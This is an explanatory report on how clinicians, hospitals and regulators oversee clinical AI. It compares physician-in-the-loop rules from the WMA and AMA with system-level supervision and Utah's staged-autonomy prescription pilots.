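# Human oversight of clinical AI and the case for healthcare-specific ethical rules

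## What clinical AI does, and what oversight and ethical rules mean

Clinical AI is artificial intelligence software whose output bears on a patient's diagnosis, treatment or monitoring. Hospitals and clinics use it to write records, read images and sort patients by urgency, and in a few places it handles routine prescriptions. Doctors, ethicists and regulators disagree about how closely people should supervise this software and whether medicine needs its own rules for it.

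An imaginary patient's case shows where clinical AI enters ordinary care. She is 67, takes tablets for high blood pressure, and arrives at an emergency department with a severe headache after a fall. While the doctor talks to her, a program transcribes the conversation and drafts the note for her record. Another program uses the note and her test results to suggest diagnoses, with bleeding inside the skull near the top of the list. The doctor orders a head CT scan. Software analyses the images, marks a suspect region and moves the scan up the radiologist's reading list. The radiologist confirms a small bleed, and the patient recovers. Months later, a program checks her record and renews her blood-pressure prescription, as AI already does in a pilot in the US state of Utah.

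These programs differ widely in how much chance they give someone to catch a mistake. The doctor reads and signs the note, so they can add the blood thinner that the draft left out. If the diagnostic program puts migraine first, the doctor can still order the scan. But if the scan software misses the bleed, the scan stays in the normal queue without anyone having decided that it should. A renewal may reach the pharmacy before any doctor has seen it, even if a recent blood test shows that the drug is harming the patient's kidneys.

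### Human oversight and its three placements

Human oversight, broadly, is any arrangement by which people can check, correct or stop an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), written by 20 researchers from fields including computer science, psychology and law, defines it more narrowly as a deliberate activity. Under this definition, an organisation gives particular people the job, trains them, and judges the result by whether harm becomes rarer or less severe. It is useful when a doctor happens to notice an odd suggestion on the screen, but a hospital cannot rely on that happening.

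Human oversight has two parts, monitoring and intervening. To monitor well, a person must have the relevant information, notice the warning sign in it, and interpret that sign correctly. To intervene, the same person needs the authority and skill to act, and an action must still be possible. A nurse who spots a wrong renewal but has no permission to cancel it can monitor but not intervene. Gaube and colleagues warn about arrangements like this, which make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

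Engineers and lawyers usually describe oversight by the person's position relative to a "loop", the repeating cycle in which a system takes in data and produces an output that affects something. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses the common division into three positions.

A person *in the loop* approves each output. When a clinician judges the output before it reaches or affects the patient, this is prior review. The World Medical Association's physician-in-the-loop rule requires prior review by a licensed physician, who has final authority over the AI's outputs. A person *on the loop* monitors a system that continues by default, and intervenes when something looks wrong. People *over the loop* set the system's objectives and limits and look at its aggregate results, without following individual cases. System-level oversight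 includes both on-the-loop and over-the-loop arrangements. People approve, monitor and can stop the system as a whole, but they do not judge each output first.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes the placements by whether the process needs the person. With a person in the loop, no output takes effect without that person's contribution. A person on the loop can redirect the process, but it can run without them. Asking what happens when the person does nothing therefore helps tell the placements apart. The table applies that question to the renewal program, and its last column gives the weaknesses that Darapaneni and colleagues attach to each placement.

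| Placement | What people do about renewals | If nobody acts | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | A doctor approves each one | No renewal goes out | Under a heavy workload, approval turns into rubber-stamping |
| On the loop | A pharmacist watches a queue and can cancel | The renewal goes out | Attention fades, or too many alerts dull it |
| Over the loop | A committee decides which drugs qualify and reviews error rates | The renewal goes out under the existing limits | Harm to one patient, or a slow loss of accuracy, comes to light late |

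Baum and Laux's test concerns only whether a person is in or on the loop. How useful that person is there is a separate, empirical question. Someone whose signature is required is in the loop even if they barely read the page, and a pharmacist on the loop who watches closely may be doing the job very well without cancelling anything.

Writers use these terms less consistently than the table implies, so two people who both say they want "a human in the loop" may want different things. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses "human in command" where others use "over the loop", meaning the power to decide when and how to use a system, or whether to use it at all. Kandikatla and Radeljić's *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) also refers to humans in command, but its example is a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI system's predictions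 of safety risks in a clinical trial. That researcher is a gate by Baum and Laux's test, and therefore in the loop. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds "out of the loop" for systems that run without direct human input.

One piece of software can also combine placements, because, as Baum and Laux point out, whether a human is in the loop depends on which decision one has in mind. With the CT software, the radiologist is in the loop for the diagnosis, since there is no report until the radiologist writes one. The radiologist is at most on the loop for the order of the reading list, because the software has already rearranged the scans. A hospital's promise that a doctor will review every AI diagnosis therefore doesn't cover the order in which patients' scans are read.

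Staged autonomy means reducing human review step by step as a system meets set benchmarks. A clinic might have a doctor approve every renewal at first, then check renewals after they have gone out, then check only a sample.

### Who does the overseeing

The organisation that makes an AI system is its developer, and the organisation that uses it, often a hospital, is its deployer. The European Union's AI Act, which covers AI in every sector, calls the developer a "provider". Under *Article 3* of the Act, a company that has someone else build a system and sells it under its own name is also a provider.

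A developer's responsibility for oversight begins before any patient is involved. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The developer either builds in the safeguards or identifies measures for the deployer to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

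Gaube and colleagues use a CT tool like the one in the emergency department to show how the work is divided after that. The radiologist who reads the scan overrides a wrong flag and corrects the report. A senior radiologist audits past decisions. A clinical safety officer watches for drift, a change in the tool's performance over time that can't be seen in a single scan. If a pattern emerges, the hospital's radiology governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, or the clinical lead can suspend it for some conditions and report the problem to the vendor. One person can hold several of these roles. The radiologist both uses the tool and helps oversee it, so the person checking the AI is often the person whose work it has just sped up.

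Regulators are the furthest removed from patient care. They decide which products may enter the market and on what evidence, and they can order a product off the market, but they rarely see individual outputs. Under the AI Act, a malfunction that leads, even indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health is a "serious incident".

Prior review is mainly the clinician's responsibility, but the developer has to supply an output that the clinician can judge. For on-the-loop oversight, the deployer has to find someone to do the monitoring, and the developer has to provide useful signals for that person to monitor. For over-the-loop oversight, committees, developers and regulators do most of the work, and the treating clinician contributes mainly by submitting reports.

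### Automation bias, deskilling and the standard of care

Three further terms come up whenever people argue about these placements.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It can lead a radiologist to agree with a false flag or to look less carefully at a scan that the software left unmarked. Article 14 of the AI Act names this bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware that they may be "automatically relying or over-relying on the output".

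Deskilling happens when clinicians lose their own skills because they rely on a tool. A doctor who always starts from the software's list of diagnoses gets less practice at diagnosing unaided. Trainees who rely on the software may never build that skill. Both problems matter for oversight because a clinician who can't read a scan unaided will have difficulty correcting the software's reading of it.

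The standard of care is the conduct a court expects of a reasonable clinician in the same situation. Courts apply it in most lawsuits over medical injury, and it changes as practice changes. Courts may come to expect doctors to consult a tool that few use today. A clinician who receives an AI suggestion can therefore breach the standard by following bad advice or by ignoring good advice.

### Principles, codes, guidance and law

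Medical ethics had a working framework long before clinical AI. In *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out four principles that medical schools still teach. Respect for autonomy means letting patients make informed, voluntary choices according to their own values. Beneficence is the duty to act in the patient's interest, and non-maleficence is the duty not to harm the patient. Justice requires distributing medical benefits fairly.

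All four principles apply to the woman in the emergency department. Autonomy bears on whether anyone tells her that software helped to read her scan. The early flag serves beneficence because a radiologist sees the bleed sooner. Non-maleficence matters because a false flag could lead to treatment she does not need, and justice is at issue if the software works less well on patients unlike those in its training data. The principles have no fixed order of importance. Automatic renewal might spare thousands of patients a gap in treatment but injure a handful, and someone still has to weigh that benefit against the harm.

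General AI principles are ethical guidelines for AI in every sector. The European Commission's 2019 document, drafted by an expert group, is typical and has seven requirements. People must be able to oversee an AI system, and someone must be answerable for what it does. The system must work reliably and safely, protect personal data, and treat different groups fairly. How it reaches its results must be transparent, and its effects on society and the environment must be considered. These requirements apply to a bank's software as much as to a hospital's, but the Commission says that how strictly they apply should depend on context. It contrasts an application that recommends an unsuitable book with one that misdiagnoses a cancer.

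Healthcare-specific rules are ethical codes, guidance or laws written for AI in patient care. The World Health Organization issued such guidance in 2021, with six principles (UN News, *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide*, 2021). Much of it overlaps with the Commission's list, but the details differ. Under the WHO's principle of autonomy, as reproduced by the Asian Development Bank (ADB), humans should "remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions" and patients must give valid informed consent.

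People in this debate often use "rules" for texts that bind in different ways. An ethical principle states a value and leaves people to judge how to apply it. A professional code, written by a professional body, turns values into duties for the members of one occupation. Where a licensing authority enforces the code, a clinician who breaches it can lose the right to practise.

In official guidance, a public body explains how it interprets people's obligations or what it recommends. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which covers software that helps clinicians make decisions, is headed "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations." Developers still study it closely because the FDA regulates medical devices. Guidance can also change quickly. The FDA issued this version on January 29, 2026, to replace one from January 6.

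Binding law is harder to change, and courts and regulators can enforce it. The FDA's guidance interprets a December 2016 statute that excludes certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA says the document only clarifies its thinking on which software is excluded. A law may not apply until some time after it is passed. Darapaneni and colleagues report that a July 2026 amendment moved the AI Act's timetable for one listed group of high-risk systems to December 2, 2027.

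### The two questions in dispute

One question is whether a clinician must judge each AI output before it affects a patient, or whether outputs may take effect while people supervise the system as a whole. The other is whether general AI principles and laws, together with existing medical law, are enough, or whether healthcare needs its own rules.

Whether clinical AI needs human oversight and whether healthcare needs its own ethical rules are separate questions, though people with strong views on one often assume it settles the other. General law differs on who must decide. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read it as requiring a human in the loop. They argue that Article 14 of the AI Act imposes a structurally different requirement, that a person be able to correct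 the system. Rules written for medicine also differ. The World Medical Association wants physician review, while Utah's pilots, whose terms were written for patient care, reduce that review in stages.

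## The case for a clinician deciding every time

Doctors' organisations are the firmest defenders of prior review. The two most relevant here are the World Medical Association, a federation of national medical associations, and the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors in the United States. Both want doctors to use clinical AI but object to letting its output replace a doctor's decision.

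### What the two associations require

The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) requires a licensed physician "rather than any user" to review "all AI outputs before they shape clinical care", so checking a sample afterwards is not enough. The physician keeps final authority over the output. If a team is treating the patient, the physician should properly consult the other licensed professionals but still has ultimate clinical responsibility. Administrative and educational systems used outside patient care and research need only "appropriate human oversight".

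Under a separate clause on accountability, final responsibility for the diagnosis, for the judgement that a treatment is warranted, and for the treatment itself "must always lie with the physician". Yet the clause also calls for developers, hospitals, regulators and others to share responsibility. These two requirements are not easy to reconcile. Probably the physician answers to the patient for the decision, while the others answer for what they contributed to it.

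The World Medical Association's earlier position was milder. Its *WMA Statement on Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2019), which the 2025 text replaced, said that AI should "augment, not replace" the work of clinicians and that physicians should help develop and manage it. It did not require a physician to review each output. The association reasoned that developers usually know the most about a system's risks, so developers and anyone who mandates a system's use must be liable when it malfunctions or gives inaccurate output. The 2025 statement still holds developers liable, but it adds the physician's final responsibility and the duty to review.

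*Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026) reprints the AMA's standing policy alongside a proposal for stricter rules. The policy requires a "qualified human" to intervene at specified points in any clinical decision that AI influences. This person must be a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI, a test of competence that the World Medical Association's rule lacks. Dermatologists are licensed physicians, but few could plan a course of radiotherapy unaided, so few would qualify to approve an AI's plan for one. The AMA also wants the physician to step in earlier as the potential for harm increases. It wants a qualified human in the loop "with few exceptions", which is a weaker demand than "all AI outputs".

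In June 2026, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) directed it to seek laws on autonomous and semiautonomous AI tools for diagnosis, prescribing and care management, according to Henry (2026) in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. Such tools would have to work within a physician-led team, "be used at the direction of the treating physician", and have auditable data showing that they are safe and effective. *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, an AMA press release about the same meeting, describes AI as an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". The delegates also opposed using AI in place of physician review when insurers decide whether to cover a treatment.

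Direction is a looser requirement than review. A doctor who enrols her patients in a renewal program and sets its limits is arguably directing it, even if she never sees a renewal before it goes out. According to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, the resolution grew out of a stricter Texas policy that opposed any use of AI as an independent diagnostic or prescriptive tool.

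The AMA's later steps don't settle how much independence it would accept. In October 2026 it published a framework for agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks largely on their own. Bruce (2026), in *AMA*, reported the framework's message as being that such AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, which implies that some of it could. A policy on licensing followed in November. It is the subject of the American Medical Association's *Who can be licensed as a physician?*, and the answer in the title is "Not AI". Together, the AMA's policies amount to a strong presumption in favour of physician control. The World Medical Association's rule is a purer example of prior review.

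### Arguments that weaken as AI improves

Five arguments support prior review, and a good way to test them is to ask how much of each would still hold if AI made fewer errors than doctors. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) describes an August 2026 opinion piece in the medical journal *JAMA* by former White House health adviser Zeke Emanuel and others, who argue that AI is or soon will be better than doctors at providing care. If they are right, two of the five arguments are weaker.

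One argument for having a clinician review every output is that a sound decision depends on facts about the particular patient, and some of those facts are not in the record. A clinician who meets the patient may learn that she stopped taking her tablets a month ago, or that she lives alone and can't read the label. The clinician can use such facts to stop a bad output only by reviewing it before it takes effect.

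The premises are plausible, but a system's error rate among real patients already includes errors caused by missing facts. An AI could lack all these facts and still do better than doctors overall. Review would then be worthwhile only if reviewers corrected more outputs than they spoiled. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI is wrong about 100 of every 1,000 patients, and that a reviewer catches half of those errors but wrongly overrides 5% of the correct outputs. The reviewer fixes 50 cases and spoils 45, a small gain. If the AI improves until it is wrong about only 20 patients, the same reviewer fixes 10 cases and spoils 49.

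This arithmetic gives every error equal weight. A reviewer who reliably caught the few fatal errors could justify review even if it led to many minor mistakes. But the argument now depends on how well clinicians perform as reviewers, which trials should measure.

The other argument is that some harm can't be undone. A surgeon can't put back a healthy organ removed by mistake, and a clot-dissolving drug given to someone with a bleed in the skull may kill within hours. A person on the loop can prevent such harm only if there is time to cancel the action. Where there isn't, a clinician must approve the action first.

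Greater accuracy makes these disasters rarer, which weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Software also repeats its mistakes. A doctor's mistaken belief harms only that doctor's patients, but a faulty update can affect patients at every hospital that installed it before anyone notices a pattern. Requiring a clinician to approve each act gives the hospital a chance to stop the mistake from being repeated.

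But the argument applies only to acts that are hard to reverse. A pharmacist can often cancel a renewal of blood-pressure tablets before the patient takes any. Waiting can also do permanent harm, for example if software flags a bleed but the scan sits in a queue until a doctor approves the flag. The AMA's approach, in which the physician steps in earlier as the potential harm grows, fits this argument better than a uniform rule does.

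### Arguments that greater accuracy leaves standing

Many treatment decisions depend on what the patient values. For example, a woman on a blood thinner has just had a small bleed inside her skull. Restarting the drug would lower her risk of a stroke but raise her risk of another bleed. Software may estimate both risks better than any doctor can, but the right choice also depends on which outcome she fears more, and no risk estimate can settle that, however accurate it is. Before treatment begins, someone has to find out what matters to her and fit the treatment to it.

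This is a strong argument for involving the patient, but a weaker one for having a physician review every output. A program could also ask her about her preferences, although a doctor who knows her may be quicker to notice that she is frightened or repeating what her son wants. Many outputs, such as whether a CT scan shows a bleed, also don't depend on anyone's values, even if the decision about what to do next does.

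The argument from duty starts from the fact that sick people have to rely on others whose work they can't check. It is reasonable to rely on someone who has promised to act for your good and who will answer for breaking that promise. A doctor has made such a promise and can lose their licence for breaking it, whereas software can't make a promise and has nothing to lose. So a licensed person must take responsibility for each decision. This argument doesn't depend on error rates, so it would hold even for software that was never wrong.

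Critics can accept all of this and still ask why doctors must review a decision before taking responsibility for it. Doctors already take responsibility for treatment that relies on automated blood tests, without rechecking each measurement. Defenders of prior review fairly reply that a blood test gives the doctor a number, and the doctor then decides. When software makes the decision itself, the doctor has no later chance to accept or refuse it, so it would be unjust to hold them responsible.

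That answer works well against a hospital that wants to automate decisions and leave its doctors to take the blame. It works less well if the hospital or the developer accepts responsibility instead. Under the AMA's standing policy, as Tyroch reprints it, developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for the systems' failures. Defenders would then have to argue that a company's liability is no substitute for a personal obligation to the patient. Many patients would agree, but the argument would no longer be about their safety, only about what they are owed.

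Patients also need someone who can explain a decision and whom they can challenge. A challenge is worth making only if that person understands the reasons and can change the outcome. A doctor who judged the AI's output beforehand can give the actual reasons for the treatment, instead of trying to reconstruct them after a complaint. Patients need this even when the output is accurate, because they may still want to know why they received the treatment.

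Prior review is one way to meet the need, but there are cheaper ones. Under the same AMA policy, patients should be able to request an additional review by a licensed clinician when AI has affected their care. But a patient who doesn't suspect a mistake won't ask for a review, and a request made after an irreversible act comes too late. The case for having a clinician judge the output first is therefore strongest when a decision is both hard to undo and open to reasonable disagreement.

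The AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, makes both kinds of argument. "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop," he told Owens, so the requirement could change as the technology improves. He also doubted that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine. If he is right, an AI could be better than every doctor at diagnosis without taking over the doctor's job.

### Medicine's own purpose and meaningful human control

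*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026), by four bioethicists at the Lithuanian University of Health Sciences, gives the most developed philosophical version of the position. It builds on Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma's argument that medicine has an "internal morality". On this view, a doctor's duties follow from the purpose of medicine, which is the good of the sick person. Illness makes people dependent, and clinicians respond with what Pellegrino called the "act of profession", a public commitment to use their knowledge for the patient's benefit.

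Clinical judgement then requires answering three questions in order: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept that AI helps with the first two. The third needs *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, which here means seeing what is right in a particular case and not only what is likely to work in most cases.

They argue that whoever answers that last question takes on responsibilities that AI cannot bear. The clinician must be able to justify applying general knowledge to this patient, and must respond to the patient as a person who is suffering. Sometimes the clinician must also recognise that a standard protocol should be set aside, for example to protect a dying patient's dignity.

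On this account, a clinician who refuses without good reason to use a tool shown to reduce errors is failing professionally, but the duty is to use the tool, not to defer to it. Omeljančiuk and colleagues also concede that clinicians are biased, tired and hurried. They reply that these weaknesses don't disappear when AI arrives, because the same clinicians become prone to relying on it too much. But this reply also counts against their position, since a clinician who over-relies on AI is a poor safeguard against its errors.

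They propose changing the conditions in which clinicians work, and they call the conditions they want "meaningful human control." They read Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as being about whether a system is safe to operate, which the developer and the hospital can largely determine before any patient arrives. Meaningful human control, by contrast, concerns whether using the output is appropriate for this patient, and only the clinician can judge that, during the encounter. A hospital may have a system with a working override function but give doctors no time to use it.

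They set out five requirements:

- Clinical judgement has priority, so a risk score counts as evidence and the clinician may choose a different treatment.
- Nobody forces clinicians to follow the software, and rejecting an output is as easy as accepting it.
- Clinicians know enough about a system to judge when it is unreliable, including its known failures and the populations in its training data.
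- Patients know when AI contributes to their care, and what its limits are.
- Clinicians decide which of the available tools to use in a given case.

The second requirement matters most in practice. For example, image-reading software could move straight to the next scan when a radiologist accepts a finding but require a written justification when they disagree. The radiologist would formally make the final decision, but the design would push them towards agreement. Prior review under those conditions would comply with the wording of the physician-in-the-loop rule but do little to serve its purpose.

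The fifth requirement is harder to defend. Omeljančiuk and colleagues say that patients' right to consent to treatment should not let them limit the clinician's choice of tools. The World Medical Association, by contrast, would let patients refuse AI-mediated interventions, where feasible, and ask for a human-only assessment. Because Omeljančiuk and colleagues emphasize the patient's values so strongly, their account ought to accommodate a patient who objects to AI.

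The emphasis on the face-to-face encounter is also a problem. Omeljančiuk and colleagues ground moral agency in medicine in that encounter, which they say AI cannot enter. But many radiologists never meet the patients whose scans they read, and nobody concludes that they have no moral responsibility. One could reply that radiologists have made the same public commitment as every other doctor. That is a good reply, but it relies on the argument from duty rather than on the encounter. Prescription renewals raise a different problem because there may be no encounter at all. A defender might say that the missing encounter is what is wrong with automating them, since a renewal is also an occasion to ask how the patient is doing.

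### Where the rule is hard to apply

The World Medical Association's physician-in-the-loop rule requires a physician to review every AI output. In the preamble to the same statement, however, the Association accepts that AI may work on its own in certain "well-defined tasks", as long as people remain accountable for what it does. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because a system working on its own produces outputs that no physician has reviewed.

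Defenders could say that independence refers only to doing the task. Software might measure a tumour without help, and a physician would check the measurement before using it. This reading makes the text consistent, but the preamble would then allow almost nothing that the rule didn't already allow. Alternatively, the preamble could be read as a real exception and the rule as a default. That would be more practical, and closer to the AMA's "few exceptions", but the association doesn't say what makes a task well defined, or who decides. Based on the moral arguments, a task could qualify if it involves no choice between values, if the system has the facts it needs, if someone can reverse a mistake in time, and if a named person answers for the results. Renewing a stable patient's tablets might pass this test, but deciding whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleed would not.

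Sorting scans by urgency is a hard case for a rule that a clinician must approve all AI outputs. If a physician had to approve each change to the reading list before it took effect, the delay could wipe out the benefit. Defenders of the rule can reasonably exempt outputs that only change the order of work, provided that a physician still reads every scan, but the rule would then no longer cover all outputs.

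The American Medical Association's competence test is also hard to reconcile with IDx-DR, a device featured in the association's *Why health care AI can’t replace medicine’s human component*. IDx-DR lets primary care physicians detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes. It is useful largely because many of those physicians could not read the images as well as an eye specialist. By the association's definition, a family doctor who can't read them that well is not qualified to review the result. Unless the device is one of the few exceptions, the rule excludes the clinics that need it most.

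Both associations also assume that a physician is available. At a rural clinic a day's travel from the nearest doctor, the alternative to an unreviewed AI output may be no diagnosis. The World Medical Association wants AI that suits the needs of low-resource settings, but makes no exception to physician review there. Supporters of physician review could propose doing it remotely, which would help where there is a good connection and a doctor with time. They could also allow an exception when no physician is available, just as people accept first aid from a bystander and still value medical training. Some will oppose even that, fearing that governments would use AI as a reason to stop training doctors and that poorer patients would be left permanently with a lower standard of care. The fear is reasonable, but without the exception, patients at that clinic may go undiagnosed.

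The requirement that the clinician be a physician may be the weakest part of the rule. In many countries, some nurses and pharmacists can legally prescribe on their own. Under a strict reading, a nurse who can choose a drug alone would need a physician's approval if software suggested the same drug. The moral arguments don't support this, because a nurse can also learn what the patient's record leaves out, discuss what matters to the patient and explain the decision, and can lose their licence.

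The World Medical Association has itself endorsed broader wording. In a joint statement to the 79th World Health Assembly with bodies representing nurses, pharmacists, dentists and physiotherapists, it asked for rules under which "licensed health professionals retain final clinical authority". The WMA's members could reply that physicians have the broadest training and should keep the final say when a case is complex or the diagnosis is uncertain. That argument would justify reserving some decisions for physicians, as many health systems already do. For other decisions, the AMA's competence test would work well with one word changed, so that the reviewer is any licensed professional who could properly make the same decision without AI.

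## The case for supervising the system instead of each decision

Two groups reject the rule that a clinician must judge every AI output, and both would rely mainly on system-level oversight instead. Sceptics of case-by-case review think the rule makes poor systems look safe, and they want institutions to provide more evidence before using AI at all. Advocates of staged autonomy think the rule wastes clinicians' time on systems that have earned some trust, and they want a way to let those systems run without it. Utah has been testing staged autonomy on real patients since January 2026.

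### False assurance

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, made the sceptics' case in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee such algorithms and found that they rest on the assumption that people can do the job. But the research suggested that people often accept bad outputs and override good ones.

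Green also argues that oversight rules that don't work cause harm themselves. They reassure officials who might otherwise have refused a doubtful system. When the system fails, they also let the agency and the vendor blame the person who signed off on each decision.

Green would replace such rules with a two-stage process. The agency must first justify using an algorithm for this kind of decision, with evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public then reviews that justification, and the agency may adopt the algorithm only if the justification is approved.

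The argument applies fairly easily to hospitals. Suppose a hospital wants to buy software that looks for bleeds on head CT scans. Under a prior review rule, it promises that a radiologist will check every result. Under Green's approach, it would have to show beforehand that radiologists working at their usual pace catch the software's mistakes. If radiologists missed most of the mistakes in a trial, the hospital could no longer count them as a safeguard and would have to find another or do without the software. Green's argument therefore doesn't justify dropping the radiologist and letting the software run alone.

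*Redefining intelligence* (van Voorst, 2025) draws on fieldwork in four hospitals and describes two cases in detail. In one, the staff knew that they were responsible for overseeing an AI system, but they trusted it naively, did not understand how it worked, and contributed little critical judgement. In the other, physicians reached diagnoses in real collaboration with the software. Two cases can't show how common either pattern is, but the first shows that staff can have a formal duty to oversee a system and still do hardly any overseeing.

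A supporter of prior review can point out that clinicians, unlike many government officials, train for years in the decisions they check. That may make them better reviewers, and a hospital could use Green's own test to prove it. The dispute is then about the burden of proof, since the World Medical Association requires review without asking for evidence that it works, whereas Green would make the institution produce that evidence first. Green's argument is also mainly about safety. A doctor who catches few errors can still find out what a patient wants and take responsibility for the treatment, provided the doctor has time to do more than sign off.

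### The cost of checking everything

Advocates of staged autonomy start from the shortage of primary care physicians. In the proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), Doctronic writes that all but five of Utah's counties have too few of these physicians in at least part of the county. Patients wait weeks or drive for hours, and some run out of medication in the meantime. Doctors spend much of the working day on refill requests.

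Suppose a doctor checks every renewal and takes two minutes on each. Checking 100,000 renewals would take about 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. If one renewal in 1,000 contained a serious error and the doctor caught half of these, the doctor would spend about 67 hours for each error caught, enough time for 200 twenty-minute appointments. Whether the review is worth it depends on how bad the errors are and what the appointments would have achieved.

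Advocates also object to comparing AI with an ideal doctor. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review, although national data on this are limited. Most states let pharmacists dispense some refills from the dispensing history alone when they can't reach the prescriber. Utah's pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill of up to a 30-day supply, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorization. For some patients, then, the realistic alternative to an AI renewal is a cursory human renewal or no renewal at all.

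This is the advocates' best argument, but the same memorandum limits it. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them, but a text conversation with software provides neither kind of information. A patient's history also matters most in long-term illness, because the question is whether a drug still suits someone whose kidney function or blood pressure may have changed.

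The estimates of benefit need similar care. The memorandum cites about 125,000 US deaths a year associated with patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting the prescription. But his examples included patients who can't afford the drug, and faster renewals would not help them much.

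Staged autonomy is meant to settle such doubts by collecting evidence while doctors still check everything. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, pilots leave the supervised stage "on evidence, not on schedule". The approach therefore depends on whether the evidence is good enough to justify each step.

### How the renewal pilot works

A 2024 Utah law, S.B. 149, created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and allowed it to temporarily relax state rules for particular companies. The agency that regulates the profession must also sign any such agreement. The agreement with Doctronic was signed in October 2025, although its title includes the word "draft". In it, Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to take action against the company for unlicensed practice as long as its AI only renews prescriptions and follows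 the agreed procedure.

The agreement leaves federal law in place. Daniel Aaron, a University of Utah law professor who is also a doctor, argued in KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) that the software meets the federal definition of a medical device. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), Doctronic's executives see the software as part of medical practice, which states regulate, and they wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

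A renewal goes through several steps:

- The patient proves their identity and photographs the old label or pill bottle.
- The software compares the prescription with Surescripts, a national database of dispensed medicines. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a clinician takes over.
- A chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent illness.
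- The software either approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not change the dose or start a new drug.
- The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician. The patient can ask for a human review at any point.

The list of permitted drugs, called the formulary, contains about 190 medicines for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It leaves out controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics. It includes levothyroxine, for an underactive thyroid, and sacubitril-valsartan, for heart failure. Both need blood tests for safe use, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) points out. This casts doubt on the statement in the office's memorandum that the formulary also leaves out drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring.

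Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed but not the patient's laboratory results. So the software could miss a recent blood test showing that a drug is harming the patient's kidneys, unless the patient mentions it. The office considered allowing renewals only when Doctronic could retrieve the patient's full record or the patient agreed to a free video appointment. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to take one of these options and record their reasons if they decline. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, according to one estimate in the memorandum, and the office feared a strict requirement would shut out the people the pilot could help most.

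Every renewal also names a licensed physician as the prescriber of record. The office's FAQ describes this physician as an accountable practitioner and says licensing standards are unchanged. But in the agreement, the Division promises not to enforce several professional conduct rules against a provider who relies on the AI and whose only role is to be the named prescriber. This weakens the argument from duty, because the physician has less to lose. Patients can still sue, though who would be held responsible for a wrong renewal is a separate problem.

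### The stages, and a second pilot for acne

The agreement with Doctronic originally required a physician to approve the first 250 patients' renewals before they went out. The office later tightened this rule, so that each group of medicines needs its own 250 reviewed prescriptions before it can advance. Under the original rule, 250 easy renewals of allergy tablets could have ended prior review for blood thinners.

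In October 2026, Utah launched more pilots, including one for acne care and one for physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The acne pilot, run by Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's because the AI diagnoses the patient and issues a first prescription. The AI may prescribe only low-risk creams and gels to adults with milder acne. A fixed rule, called a "hard stop", blocks the prescription or sends the case to a person if the patient is pregnant, is breastfeeding or has severe acne.

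| Stage | Doctronic renewals | Nolla Health acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Review before sending | A physician checks every renewal until the medicine group reaches 250 | Two physicians approve every prescription |
| Review after sending | Physicians check each of the next 1,000 | Physicians review prescriptions weekly |
| Sampling | Physicians check 5–10% of renewals each month | Physicians check at least 10% each month, plus every reported adverse event or disagreement |

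The requirement that doctors review every acne case before a prescription is sent applies only in the opening stage, although KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reported that doctors must still review every case.

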